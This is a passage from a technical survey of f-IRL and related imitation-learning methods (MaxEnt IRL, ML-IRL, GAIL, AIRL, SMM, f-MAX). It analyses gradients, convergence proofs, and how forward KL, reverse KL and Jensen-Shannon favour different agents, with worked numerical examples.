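The first term is half the exact covariance. The second term is zero when the recording contains a single trajectory, because the ten expert trajectories are then copies of it. In the third term, the factor containing M is never positive if u is accurate, since the expert's states have higher ratios and h_f decreases with u. Descent on this term therefore raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes.

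If the classifier separates the sets perfectly and there is only one recorded trajectory, almost only the third term remains under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon. It has the same direction for both, which is also the direction that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning follows. The divergence affects only the length of the step, and Ni and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels such differences by rescaling each parameter's step. So early in training, their forward KL and Jensen-Shannon versions may behave much more alike than one would expect from the formulas for h_f.

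The mixture also requires the recorded expert states to be grouped by trajectory, though not ordered, because M and G are totals over a run. States shuffled across trajectories would be enough to train the classifier but not to compute this gradient, and a hand-written density provides no trajectories. Ni and colleagues used the exact form for the reaching task and the mixture for locomotion.

They argue that the bias disappears at convergence because the agent's and the expert's *trajectory* distributions then match. But their objective compares only state marginals, which are equal for the clockwise expert and the counterclockwise imitator even though the two have no trajectory in common. The bias is harmless in that case, because u is 1 everywhere, M is constant and the mixture gradient is also zero. It matters when the marginals cannot match exactly.

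Suppose the learner has two possible runs of two steps. It can spend one step in a doorway and the next in a corridor, or both steps beside a window. The expert can stand still, and it spends both steps in the doorway in half its runs and both beside the window in the other half. The learner cannot match this. Under forward KL, it does best by taking each of its runs half the time, where the divergence is 0.347 and the exact gradient is zero. The mixture gradient is not zero there. With α = 1 and one reward per state, it moves the learner until it takes the doorway run 59% of the time, where the divergence is 0.364. After that, the learner's behaviour stays the same, but each update still raises the doorway's reward and lowers the corridor's by the same amount. In practice, something else has to stop this drift, such as the limits of −10 and 10 that Ni and colleagues put on the reward network's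 output.

### Making the nested loop affordable

Step 1 of the algorithm is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ni and colleagues trained their experts with SAC for 1 million steps on the one-legged "hopper" and 3 million on each of the other simulated walkers. Repeating this training after every small change to the reward would be far too slow, so they cut the work in each round.

| Per round | Reaching task | Locomotion |
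|---|---|---|
| Policy training | 10 episodes | 10 episodes |
| Reward updates | 2 | 1 |
| Source of u | kernel estimate from 1,000 trajectories | classifier |
| Trajectories in the covariance | agent only | 10 agent, 10 expert |

Ten episodes are enough to make progress because the policy and value networks start from where the previous round ended, a *warm start*. In the reaching task, the learner also keeps its *replay buffer*, the store of past steps from which SAC learns. The buffer holds 12,000 steps, or 40 rounds of 300 steps each. Old steps stay useful if the learner scores them with the new reward, because changing the reward doesn't alter the dynamics.

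These savings apply only to policy training. In the reaching task, policy training used 240,000 simulated steps over 800 rounds, while the kernel estimates used 24 million. A classifier can work from far fewer agent states, which is another reason to prefer recordings when simulation is slow. In a later comparison by Chen and colleagues, one iteration of f-IRL took 16 to 85 seconds, depending on the task, compared with 3 to 14 seconds for GAIL and 93 to 166 for ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method.

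Theorem 4.1 describes how the soft-optimal policy changes with the reward, but the learner computes the theorem's covariance from a policy that is never fully soft-optimal, because it is still adapting to the last reward update. The result is therefore not the gradient of the divergence, even with perfect density ratios and unlimited samples. Ni and colleagues do not prove that their procedure converges.

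### What is proved about convergence

A related objective does have a guarantee. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the expert's actions most likely. This is the method called ML-IRL above. The gradient of their objective is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{agent}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

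The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. This gradient contains no density ratio, so no kernel or classifier is needed to estimate one. With a state-only reward, the actions drop out too, so the learner needs only states from the expert.

ML-IRL also alternates between a partial policy update and one reward step, but the proof controls how far the policy lags. Let e_k be the largest error in the soft values in round k. One round of exact soft policy improvement shrinks the old error by the factor γ, and moving the reward adds a new error in proportion to the size of the move:

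$$e_k\le\gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert$$

L_q measures how sensitive the soft values are to the reward parameters. If every reward step has length δ, the error settles at no more than 2L_qδ/(1 − γ), which is 200L_qδ for γ = 0.99. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy close to soft-optimal. With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, both the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and the average squared gradient shrink as 1/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

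The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear in its parameters, that point is also the global optimum. The proof assumes the reward's gradient changes smoothly with its parameters, which is not true of ReLU networks such as those Ni and colleagues used. It also assumes exact soft values, but Zeng and colleagues used a few SAC steps per round in their experiments.

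Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, point out that this leaves the practical version of ML-IRL without a guarantee. They take a single learning step on the soft values per round instead of computing them exactly, and they learn the values faster than the reward. For very wide two-layer networks, they prove that the method comes within ε of the globally optimal reward in O(ε⁻⁸) steps, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. Their analysis also assumes a finite set of actions, so it does not cover continuous motor torques.

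Chen and colleagues instead prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next if the learner solves for the policy exactly. Each update maximises an approximation to the likelihood minus a penalty for changing the reward. The constant in the penalty is so large that the steps become tiny. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99, the constant is about 1.1 billion. Their practical algorithm uses a much smaller, adjustable coefficient, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

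This result would extend to part of f-IRL if another claim by Chen and colleagues were correct. They state that for state-only rewards, the gradient of forward KL between state marginals is proportional to the gradient of the likelihood. That is true for one-step runs but not in general. In a two-step example, the robot first enters either the doorway or the near half. From the doorway it can continue to the far half or turn back to the near half, but from the near half it can only stay. With all rewards at zero and α = 1, the robot makes each of the three possible runs a third of the time. The expert enters the doorway as often as the robot does but always continues to the far half. With no discounting, the likelihood gradient for the doorway's reward is zero, because the robot and the expert visit the doorway equally often. A forward KL step of size 1 raises that reward by 0.11, because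 only runs through the doorway reach the far half.

Other recent guarantees concern different objectives. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) assumes that the policies explore enough and that some reward in the class makes the expert nearly optimal. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves convergence to a stationary point, assuming the bias in the reward gradient is at most proportional to the error in the learned values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the min-max form, in which the reward and policy are optimized against each other, and one of its constants is smaller by a factor of T when the dynamics are deterministic. As of October 2026, no published guarantee appears to cover an f-divergence between state marginals, and Chen and colleagues list divergences other than KL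 as future work.

Such a proof would be harder than the one for likelihood. With a linear reward and deterministic dynamics, the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also global. Even under these assumptions, the log-density of a state that several runs can reach is a difference of two convex functions and need not be concave. Under forward KL, very large density ratios at states the agent rarely visits can also make gradient estimates from a limited number of runs extremely noisy. A proof for the exact gradient would not cover the locomotion experiments, where Ni and colleagues followed the mixture gradient.

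## How related methods use the same mismatch

f-IRL uses h_f to correct a reward. Several other methods use the same quantity to correct the policy instead. They can end with an agent that imitates the expert, but they leave no reward from which to train another one.

### Correcting the policy directly

Suppose the adjustable parameters φ belong to the policy network itself, with no reward in between. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a formula for this case. In the notation used here it reads

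$$\nabla_\phi L_f=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'>t}h_f\big(u(s_{t'})\big)\right]$$

This gradient has the same structure as the earlier one for random dynamics, with the policy's parameters in place of the reward's. Like the earlier one, it is exact for any dynamics. It is also the ordinary policy gradient for an agent whose reward in each state s is −h_f(u(s)), so a learner can alternate between estimating u and improving the policy a little on that reward.

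The improvement has to be small. Agent A in the two-halves room has ratios of 1.8 in the far half and 0.2 in the near half. If the learner froze these ratios and trained the policy fully, the agent would spend all its time in the far half, where the expert spends only 90% of its time. Training on the next estimate would then send the agent back to the near half.

State marginal matching (SMM), proposed in 2019 by Lee and colleagues, two of whom later worked on f-IRL, deals with this by averaging over past policies. It minimises reverse KL with the reward log ρ_E(s) − log q(s), where q is a model of the agent's density. Ni and colleagues describe SMM as a game in which the policy maximises the average of this reward and q minimises it. Each responds to the average of the other's past choices, a procedure called *fictitious play*. If every run in the two-halves room had to stay in one half,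 the agent would settle into about nine runs in the far half for each run in the near half. The average over its past policies would then match the expert even if no single policy did. The learner therefore has to store a history of policies and densities.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, extend the adversarial approach of GAIL to other f-divergences. Their method, f-MAX, trains a function 𝒯(s, a) to maximise

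$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{expert}}[\mathcal{T}(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{agent}}[f^*(\mathcal{T}(s,a))],\qquad f^*(x)=\max_u\,\big(ux-f(u)\big)$$

It then trains the policy on the reward f\*(𝒯). The optimal 𝒯 is f′(u), and f\*(f′(u)) = u f′(u) − f(u), which equals −h_f(u). The ratio u compares state-action pairs, so the standard version needs the expert's actions. But Ghasemipour and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to push objects using only hand-written state distributions.

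They wanted to know why adversarial methods imitate so much better than behaviour cloning when there are few demonstrations, and they concluded that matching the state marginal contributes most. A standard identity separates the two parts of the problem:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a),\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s),\rho_\pi(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

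Behaviour cloning minimises only the last term, while the forward KL version of f-IRL minimises only the state term, which Ghasemipour and colleagues found most important.

### The trouble with forward KL

According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, f-MAX does not work for forward KL. Its reward would be u, whose average over the agent's own states is ∫ρ_E(s) ds = 1 for every policy that reaches all the expert's states. Agent A averages 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Agent B, which almost never enters the near half, averages 0.9999 × 0.90 + 0.0001 × 1000 = 1, so the average reward cannot be used to tell which agent is better.

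The gradient is still correct if the learner holds u fixed during each small step, and Bourdrez and colleagues trained successfully on this signal. The constant average is a problem only if the learner uses the return to measure progress.

Ghasemipour and colleagues replace the reward with one that does have an informative average. Their forward KL method, FAIRL, uses

$$r=e^{h}\,(-h)=-u\log u,\qquad h=\log D-\log(1-D)=\log u$$

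Its average over the agent's visits is −KL(expert, agent), which is −0.368 for Agent A and −0.596 for Agent B, so the better agent now gets the higher score. But a policy update treats the reward as fixed, so using −u log u can move the policy in the wrong direction. The table compares rewards for Agent A, omitting constants that do not affect the gradient. The GAIL row uses the reward as Ghasemipour and colleagues describe it.

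| Method | Reward | Near half, u = 0.2 | Match, u = 1 | Far half, u = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMM, f-MAX with reverse KL | log u | −1.61 | 0 | 0.59 |
| f-MAX with Jensen-Shannon | log(1+u) | 0.18 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| GAIL | log D = log(u/(1+u)) | −1.79 | −0.69 | −0.44 |
| Direct gradient of forward KL | u | 0.20 | 1 | 1.80 |
| FAIRL | −u log u | 0.32 | 0 | −1.06 |

Agent A should go to the far half more often. The reward in every row encourages this except FAIRL's, which favours the near half. The average of −u log u depends on the policy through both the states the agent visits and u itself. The full derivative includes both effects and gives the signal u, but an ordinary policy update includes only the effect of the states visited.

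When the agent's distribution is close to the expert's, the error reverses the direction of the update, because −u log u has slope −1 at u = 1 while u has slope +1. With an accurate classifier and small steps, FAIRL would move the agent away from the expert, so any success it has in practice can't come from gradient descent on forward KL.

A later method, f-PG (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), also follows a policy gradient. Bourdrez and colleagues describe it as matching the final state of each run, which makes the gradient noisy when runs are long.

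### What is left after a match

When the agent matches the expert, u is 1 everywhere and −h_f(u) is constant, so a new agent could learn nothing from it. The same is true of the output of GAIL's discriminator.

f-IRL stops changing its reward at the same moment, for the same reason, but the reward it has built up by then is not constant. In the earlier one-step example, the expert visited three states 45%, 10% and 45% of the time. At the match, f-IRL's two outer rewards exceed the middle one by 1.50, and a new soft-optimal agent trained on them reproduces the expert's shares. A direct policy method ends with the same shares but three equal rewards, from which a new agent would visit each state a third of the time.

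Ni and colleagues distinguish the methods by which optimization is nested inside the other. In f-IRL, the policy is the best response to the reward, so optimizing a policy on the final reward recovers the final policy. In GAIL, f-MAX and SMM, the reward is the best response to the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. f-IRL's reward also changes throughout training, but it is stationary in the sense that it still works after training ends.

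Part of SMM's reward, log ρ_E(s), is also fixed, but it can't replace a learned reward. If the target is a uniform density over a room, log ρ_E is constant, and an agent trained on it alone would wander near its starting point. Ni and colleagues learned rewards for this target with all three versions of f-IRL. These rewards increase with distance from the starting corner, which compensates for the agent's tendency to linger there. The discriminators of GAIL and f-MAX had a different pattern that does not lead to uniform coverage.

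A stationary reward depends on the temperature at which it was learned. At α = 1, the gap of 1.50 reproduces the expert, which visits the middle state once in ten runs. At α = 0.2, an agent trained on the same three rewards would visit that state about once in 3,700 runs.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL; Ziebart et al., 2008) also learns a stationary reward. It minimises the forward KL between the expert's and the agent's distributions over whole trajectories, including actions. Both distributions have the same start-state probabilities and dynamics, so these cancel, leaving the mismatch in action probabilities along the expert's trajectories. Behaviour cloning minimises the same mismatch, but MaxEnt IRL considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen class. Minimising this mismatch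 is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions, as ML-IRL does.

For a state-only reward, write g(s) for ∇_θ r_θ(s), and L_ME and L_FKL for the objectives of MaxEnt IRL and the forward KL version of f-IRL. Where Theorem 4.1 is exact,

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{ME}}=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u(s_t)-1\big)\,g(s_t)\right]$$

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{FKL}}=-\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}\big(u(s_t)-1\big)\,g(s_{t'})\right]$$

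The MaxEnt IRL line subtracts the expert's average of g from the agent's and multiplies the result by T/α. It has this form because weighting the agent's states by u turns their average of g into the expert's. The f-IRL line follows from Theorem 4.1 by setting h_f = −u and expanding the covariance.

Apart from the factor 1/T, the two lines differ only in the products where t and t′ are different steps. MaxEnt IRL multiplies each ratio only by the reward derivative at the same step, while f-IRL also multiplies it by the derivatives at all the other steps of the run. When T = 1 there are no other steps, so the gradients are identical.

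The extra products explain why, in the earlier two-step example, f-IRL raised the doorway's reward while the likelihood gradient left it unchanged. These products multiply the far half's ratio of 2 by the reward derivative at the doorway, one step earlier. MaxEnt IRL raises the reward at the far half directly, and the soft-optimal policy then uses the doorway to get there.

### Where the two methods end up

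If the reward has one free value for each state, the MaxEnt IRL gradient for state s is (T/α)(ρ_θ(s) − ρ_E(s)), which is zero only if the agent visits that state as often as the expert does. So although MaxEnt IRL compares whole trajectories, the agent's state marginal equals the expert's at the optimum, and every f-divergence between the two marginals is zero.

f-IRL ends at the same place if the expert's marginal is realizable. Its gradient is zero only if every possible trajectory has the same total of h_f. In that case the average of h_f is the same over the expert's states as over the agent's. But h_f falls as u rises, and the expert spends relatively more time where u is high, so its average must be lower unless u is 1 everywhere. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, only one soft-optimal trajectory distribution has a given state marginal. The two methods therefore produce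 the same policy, and their rewards can differ only in ways that do not affect it.

When the expert is realizable, no choice of divergence gives f-IRL a better final policy than MaxEnt IRL's. MaxEnt IRL is also simpler because it needs no density ratio when it has recorded expert demonstrations, and its gradient remains correct under random dynamics.

The results can differ when an exact match is impossible. Suppose each run goes either from the window to the doorway or from the doorway to the corridor. A designer asks for 60% of the time at the window, 20% in the doorway and 20% in the corridor. No policy can do this, because every run spends half its time in the doorway.

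| | Share of runs that start at the window | Time at window, doorway, corridor | Forward KL between marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 75% | 37.5%, 50%, 12.5% | 0.193 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 90% | 45%, 50%, 5% | 0.267 |

f-IRL gives the window three times as much time as the corridor, as the designer asked. MaxEnt IRL instead preserves the difference of 40 percentage points between them. Its rewards also drift, because each update lowers the doorway's reward and raises the other two without changing the agent's behaviour. A short recording can create a similar mismatch, since the states in a few runs rarely form a distribution that any policy could reproduce exactly.

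### Is f-IRL maximum likelihood?

The example of the doorway and the far half contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that f-IRL with forward KL maximises likelihood. Their proof shows where the argument fails.

They begin by writing the likelihood gradient as a covariance between u and g over all the agent's states. This is correct, and it agrees with the MaxEnt IRL formula above. They then write f-IRL's gradient in terms of averages over each run, which is also correct apart from constants and a sign. The averages combine according to the law of total covariance:

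$$\mathrm{cov}_{s\sim\rho_\theta}(u,g)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathrm{cov}_{s\in\tau}(u,g)\big]+\mathrm{cov}_\tau(\bar u_\tau,\bar g_\tau)$$

The bars denote averages over the states of one run. When multiplied by −T/α, the left side is the MaxEnt IRL gradient and the last term is the f-IRL gradient. The remaining term measures how u and g vary together *within* a run.

Chen and colleagues replace the within-run term with the whole left side. This is valid only if the last term is zero, which means f-IRL's gradient is already zero. If all the averages are on the same scale, the remaining terms cancel and the argument implies that f-IRL's gradient is zero for every reward. The published proof gets a nonzero multiple of the likelihood gradient because it applies a factor of 1 − γ to some terms but not others.

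In the doorway example, the covariance between u and the doorway's indicator is −0.056 within runs and 0.056 between runs. These cancel, so the likelihood gradient is zero. f-IRL uses only the between-run part, which gives the 0.11 increase found earlier.

The conclusion holds when nothing varies within a run, as in all one-step runs and longer runs that stay in a single state. The disputed step is still wrong in these cases, because the within-run term is zero and the left side usually is not. When the expert is realizable and each state has its own free reward, f-IRL and maximum likelihood also share a solution, though they take different paths to it.

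### What AIRL optimises

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from the 2017 paper by Fu and colleagues, tries to combine GAIL's training with a reusable reward. It builds the current policy into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{F(s,a)}}{e^{F(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals F − log π, where F is the learned reward. Because the policy's probability enters as a separate term, F can in principle stay fixed while the policy changes. A later section covers the conditions under which F transfers to other dynamics.

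Fu and colleagues derived AIRL as a form of MaxEnt IRL, but Ni and colleagues dispute that it is one. MaxEnt IRL needs an average over the behaviour of an agent that is soft-optimal for the current reward. AIRL instead draws samples from a mixture of expert and agent behaviour and reweights them. The correct weight contains the soft-optimal agent's probability of each state-action pair, but AIRL replaces this probability with e^F times the current policy's state distribution. Ni and colleagues show that the two agree only at the global optimum, where the policy is soft-optimal for the reward and matches the expert. They conclude that before this point AIRL is "possibly optimizing a biased objective".

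The objection applies to training, not to the final solution, and it applies in part to f-IRL's own unweighted mixture gradient.

Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret AIRL differently. They regard it as f-MAX with reverse KL between state-action distributions. Ni and colleagues reply that this assumes an ordinary discriminator, free to take any value, trained to its optimum. If AIRL's structured discriminator reached the same optimum, then

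$$F(s,a)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\theta(s,a)}+\log\pi(a\mid s)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}$$

Their published formula omits the logarithm, but with or without it, F would depend on the current policy and could not be a stationary reward. They infer from this that AIRL does not optimise reverse KL.

That inference is too strong. Subtracting log π from F leaves the log of the state-action ratio, which is the reward for reverse KL. A fully trained, flexible discriminator would therefore give the policy the correct reverse KL gradient. But the argument does show that F cannot also be stationary during training. Once the state marginals match, F is fixed at log π_E(a | s). At α = 1, a new agent trained on this F in the same environment would recover the expert's policy.

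This final F depends on the action, so it is not a state-only reward. When AIRL restricts F to a state reward plus a shaping term, the discriminator may be unable to reach the optimum that both descriptions rely on, in which case neither is exact.

### Recent variants

Successor feature matching (Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the density ratio. Chen and colleagues explain that it closes the gap in return between expert and agent by matching their *successor features*, the expected discounted sums of chosen features of the states each policy will visit. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, equal successor features imply equal returns, whatever the weights.

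With one feature per state, this means matching discounted state visits. The training signal can be the difference between the expert's and agent's shares instead of their ratio. For Agent B, the ratio in the near half is 1000, but the difference is only 0.0999 and is much easier to estimate from a small sample. If the learner uses this difference to correct the policy directly, the signal also vanishes when the agent matches the expert, leaving no stationary reward.

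Bourdrez and colleagues apply state-marginal matching to image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps with a trained neural network called a denoiser. Other choices, such as how much fresh noise to add at each step, usually require a compute-intensive search over fixed settings. Bourdrez and colleagues leave the denoiser unchanged and train a policy to make these choices as the image develops.

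The state is the partly denoised image together with its noise level, and the action is one of a small set of adjustments. The expert's states are real images with the appropriate amount of noise added, and the designer chooses how often each noise level appears among them. There are no expert trajectories or actions. A discriminator estimates u, and the learner follows the policy gradient given at the start of this section, with limits on how far each update can move the policy. The method doesn't learn a reward because it only needs to produce a trained sampler.

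On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, training the policy took about 161 exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). A search over three settings with eight values each would take 1,437, but a search over two settings with five values each would take only 70, less than training the policy. Image quality was close to that of hand-tuned samplers. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the forward KL policy improved FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, from 2.07 to 2.02 when it controlled how strongly the sampler follows the class label. When it controlled added noise, FID worsened from 1.98 to 2.01.

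The choice of divergence had a small but consistent effect. In all eight combinations of dataset and adjustment type, forward KL had higher *recall*, which measures how much of the variety in the real images the sampler covers. Reverse KL had equal or higher *precision*, which measures how realistic individual images are. The differences were at most 1.4 percentage points.

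## What forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon each favour

The three divergences can favour different agents only when the agent cannot match the expert exactly. The dynamics may make some states unreachable, or the run may be too short to reach them. The temperature may force more randomness than the expert shows. The policy network may be too simple to represent the right behaviour, or the reward class may contain no function that produces it.

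### Three outcomes and two agents

Suppose a robot has to get past a pillar. The expert spends 49% of its time to the left of the pillar, 2% scraping against it and 49% to the right. The learner steers so coarsely that it has only two possible policies. One gives a spread agent, which uses both sides but often hits the pillar, and the other gives a one-sided agent, which nearly always goes left.

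| | Left, pillar, right | Density ratios u | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread agent | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 1.63, 0.05, 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.128 |
| One-sided agent | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.40, 9.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.138 |

Forward KL is mode-covering and clearly favours the spread agent. The largest term in the one-sided agent's score comes from the right-hand side, where the expert spends 49% of its time, 9.8 times as much as the agent does (0.49 × log 9.8 = 1.12). Reverse KL is mode-seeking and clearly favours the one-sided agent, because the spread agent spends 40% of its time at the pillar, 20 times as much as the expert does (0.40 × log 20 = 1.20). Jensen-Shannon is almost the same for both agents. If the spread agent spent 43% of its time at the pillar instead of 40%, its Jensen-Shannon value would rise to 0.142 and the order would reverse, but the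 two KL rankings would not change.

The function h_f from Theorem 4.1 explains the pattern. It measures how the divergence changes when the agent spends more time in a state. The table gives h_f relative to its value where the two state densities are equal. The Jensen-Shannon values use Ni and colleagues' doubled scale.

| | Pillar, spread agent (u = 0.05) | As u goes to 0 | Right side, one-sided agent (u = 9.8) | As u grows |
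|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.95 | rises to 1 | −8.80 | falls in proportion to u |
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | rises without limit | −2.28 | falls as log u |
| JS | 0.64 | rises to 0.69 | −1.69 | falls as log u |

Like forward KL, Jensen-Shannon caps the penalty for visiting states the expert rarely visits. Like reverse KL, it responds slowly when the policy neglects states the expert does visit. The divergence itself never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69.

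The same split can arise inside f-IRL when the reward is too simple. Suppose the three places are at positions −1, 0 and 1, each run lasts one step, α = 1, and the reward is linear, r = θ × position. A linear reward cannot peak on both sides. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon are lowest at θ = 0, where the reward is flat and the agent goes to each place a third of the time. Reverse KL is lowest when the reward is steep, at θ ≈ 2.1 or −2.1, where the agent spends 88% of its time on one side, 11% at the pillar and 1% on the other side.

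### Coverage in the objective and in the samples

Training with a mode-covering objective may still miss modes, because the learner estimates the gradient from the agent's own runs, which may never reach them.

For one-step runs, the exact forward KL gradient for the reward at a place is the agent's share minus the expert's, all divided by α. As the agent stops visiting the right-hand side, this gradient tends to −0.49/α, so the pull towards the missing mode stays strong. Under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, the gradient includes the agent's share multiplied by a logarithm, and it tends to zero as the share shrinks.

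The learner has to estimate that pull from runs, though. Suppose it uses batches of 1,000 one-step runs and knows u exactly. If the agent goes right 5% of the time, about 50 runs per batch do so, and the estimate of the expert's share is typically off by 14%. If the agent goes right once in 10,000 runs, nine batches in ten contain no such run and give an estimate of zero. A batch with one such run gives 4.9, ten times the true value of 0.49. The average over many batches is right, but a learner that updates after each batch gets mostly zeros and occasionally a far too large estimate. The mixture gradient would help, but it needs expert trajectories, and a target with several goals is often easiest to write by hand.

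*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) found similar estimator effects in a neighbouring problem. It measured the critical setting at which a fine-tuned model's coverage falls below one half. This setting was far smaller for forward KL than for reverse KL on one-dimensional grids, about equal in two dimensions and slightly larger for forward KL in three. The paper's numerical theory, which is for a different test case, has a constant ratio of 1.24 and does not predict this change with dimension. The paper attributes the change to the estimator and the geometry.

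### Experiments with hand-written densities

Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on the two-joint reaching arm with one Gaussian target and with an equal mixture of two. The two goals are 0.30 units apart, about six standard deviations, and both centres lie on the edge of the arm's reach. Because part of each target is unreachable, forward KL to the full target is infinite for every policy. The forward and reverse KL gradients still work because they use u only where the fingertip goes, and they move the policy towards the reachable part of the target.

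The evaluation compared 30,000 agent states with those of 10,000 target samples that fell inside the observation space, using an estimator based on nearest-neighbour distances. The forward KL version of f-IRL beat the baselines on forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon version beat them on reverse KL. If the objective alone determined the result, one would expect the reverse KL version to stand out on reverse KL.

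The comparison with other methods is somewhat unfair to the baselines. They need expert samples, which Ni and colleagues supplied by reweighting the agent's own states with an estimated density ratio. MaxEnt IRL, GAIL and the others could therefore learn about a goal only after the agent had visited it. Ni and colleagues could easily have sampled directly from a Gaussian instead, as they did for the evaluation. The published results are also divergence curves, which don't show how each agent divided its time between the two goals.

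In a second experiment, a point moves around a 4 × 4 room, and the target is a single Gaussian in the middle (standard deviation 0.5). Ni and colleagues show the rewards learned under forward and reverse KL and describe them as mode-covering and mode-seeking. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the target has only one mode. All the methods also brought both KL divergences close to zero, so the agents nearly matched the target, and at an exact match the two rewards could differ only in ways that don't affect behaviour. The visible difference may come from places the agent seldom visits, where the reward has little effect on the score. For the uniform target in the larger room, Ni and colleagues found similar reward maps under all three divergences, as one would expect when a near match is possible.

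Ghasemipour and colleagues used only reverse KL, and their agents did not collapse onto part of the target. A point traced a figure of eight over 120 steps in one task and a two-turn spiral over 480 steps in another. A seven-joint arm drew a wave on the surface of an imaginary cylinder. A Fetch robot pushed a block around a region of 0.35 by 0.50 simulator units, where the target density was uniform except for a hole around the block's starting area.

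Ghasemipour and colleagues present these results as pictures and videos, without divergence values. The shapes are also connected. The point can move up to one unit per step, and following the centre line of the figure of eight at the target's pace requires steps of at most 0.89 units. One run can therefore trace the whole curve, so the agent doesn't have to choose a part of it. They warn that disconnected modes may be very hard for a policy to discover, but their examples mostly avoid this difficulty.

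### Demonstrations with two modes

In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider a driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. A policy that outputs a Gaussian of fixed width around one steering angle can't do both, and if it averages the two it drives into the obstacle. They argue that imitating one of the expert's modes is enough in many tasks, and that reverse KL is the right objective for this. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) likewise notes that forward KL's averaging can be dangerous and that researchers often favour reverse KL for imitation.

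The first task in Ke and colleagues' paper has one state and three actions. The expert chooses a and b equally often and never chooses c. The learner has three policies: A always chooses a, B always chooses b, and M sometimes chooses c but otherwise chooses a and b equally often. Ke and colleagues computed the divergences exactly for every policy. Reverse KL was lowest for a single-mode policy (A or B) and forward KL was lowest for M, with Jensen-Shannon in between.

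The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216 for policy A. It is lower for M if M chooses c less than half the time, and higher if M chooses c more often than that. Forward KL is infinite for A because A never chooses b, so it is lower for M even if M chooses c 99% of the time.

The second task is a 3 × 3 grid with an undesirable centre cell and noise in both the controls and the transitions. Ke and colleagues again enumerated the policies. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's modes, while the best under both forward KL and Jensen-Shannon interpolated between modes, which they call unsafe. Policy-gradient training gave the same result. They also found that sample-based estimates of forward KL and Jensen-Shannon were often well below the true values for the policies that looked best, so a learner that relies on these estimates can be too optimistic about the policies it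 chooses.

Enumeration removes estimation error, so these results support the usual account of the objectives. But the first task is designed so that no available policy can match the expert, which chooses a and b half the time each. f-IRL with a separate reward for each action could come as close to this expert as desired by giving a and b equal rewards and c a very low one. All three divergences would then lead to the same policy. Ke and colleagues also ran simulated robots, but those experts had a single mode, and the learners needed some of the true reward mixed into their training signal to converge reliably, so those runs provide little evidence about mode choice.

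### Disputes about the usual account

Two lines of work show that the direction of the KL divergence often explains less than the labels suggest. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) studies the step in which a reinforcement learner improves its policy. In this step, the learner uses either forward or reverse KL to move a policy network towards a target distribution over actions, with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

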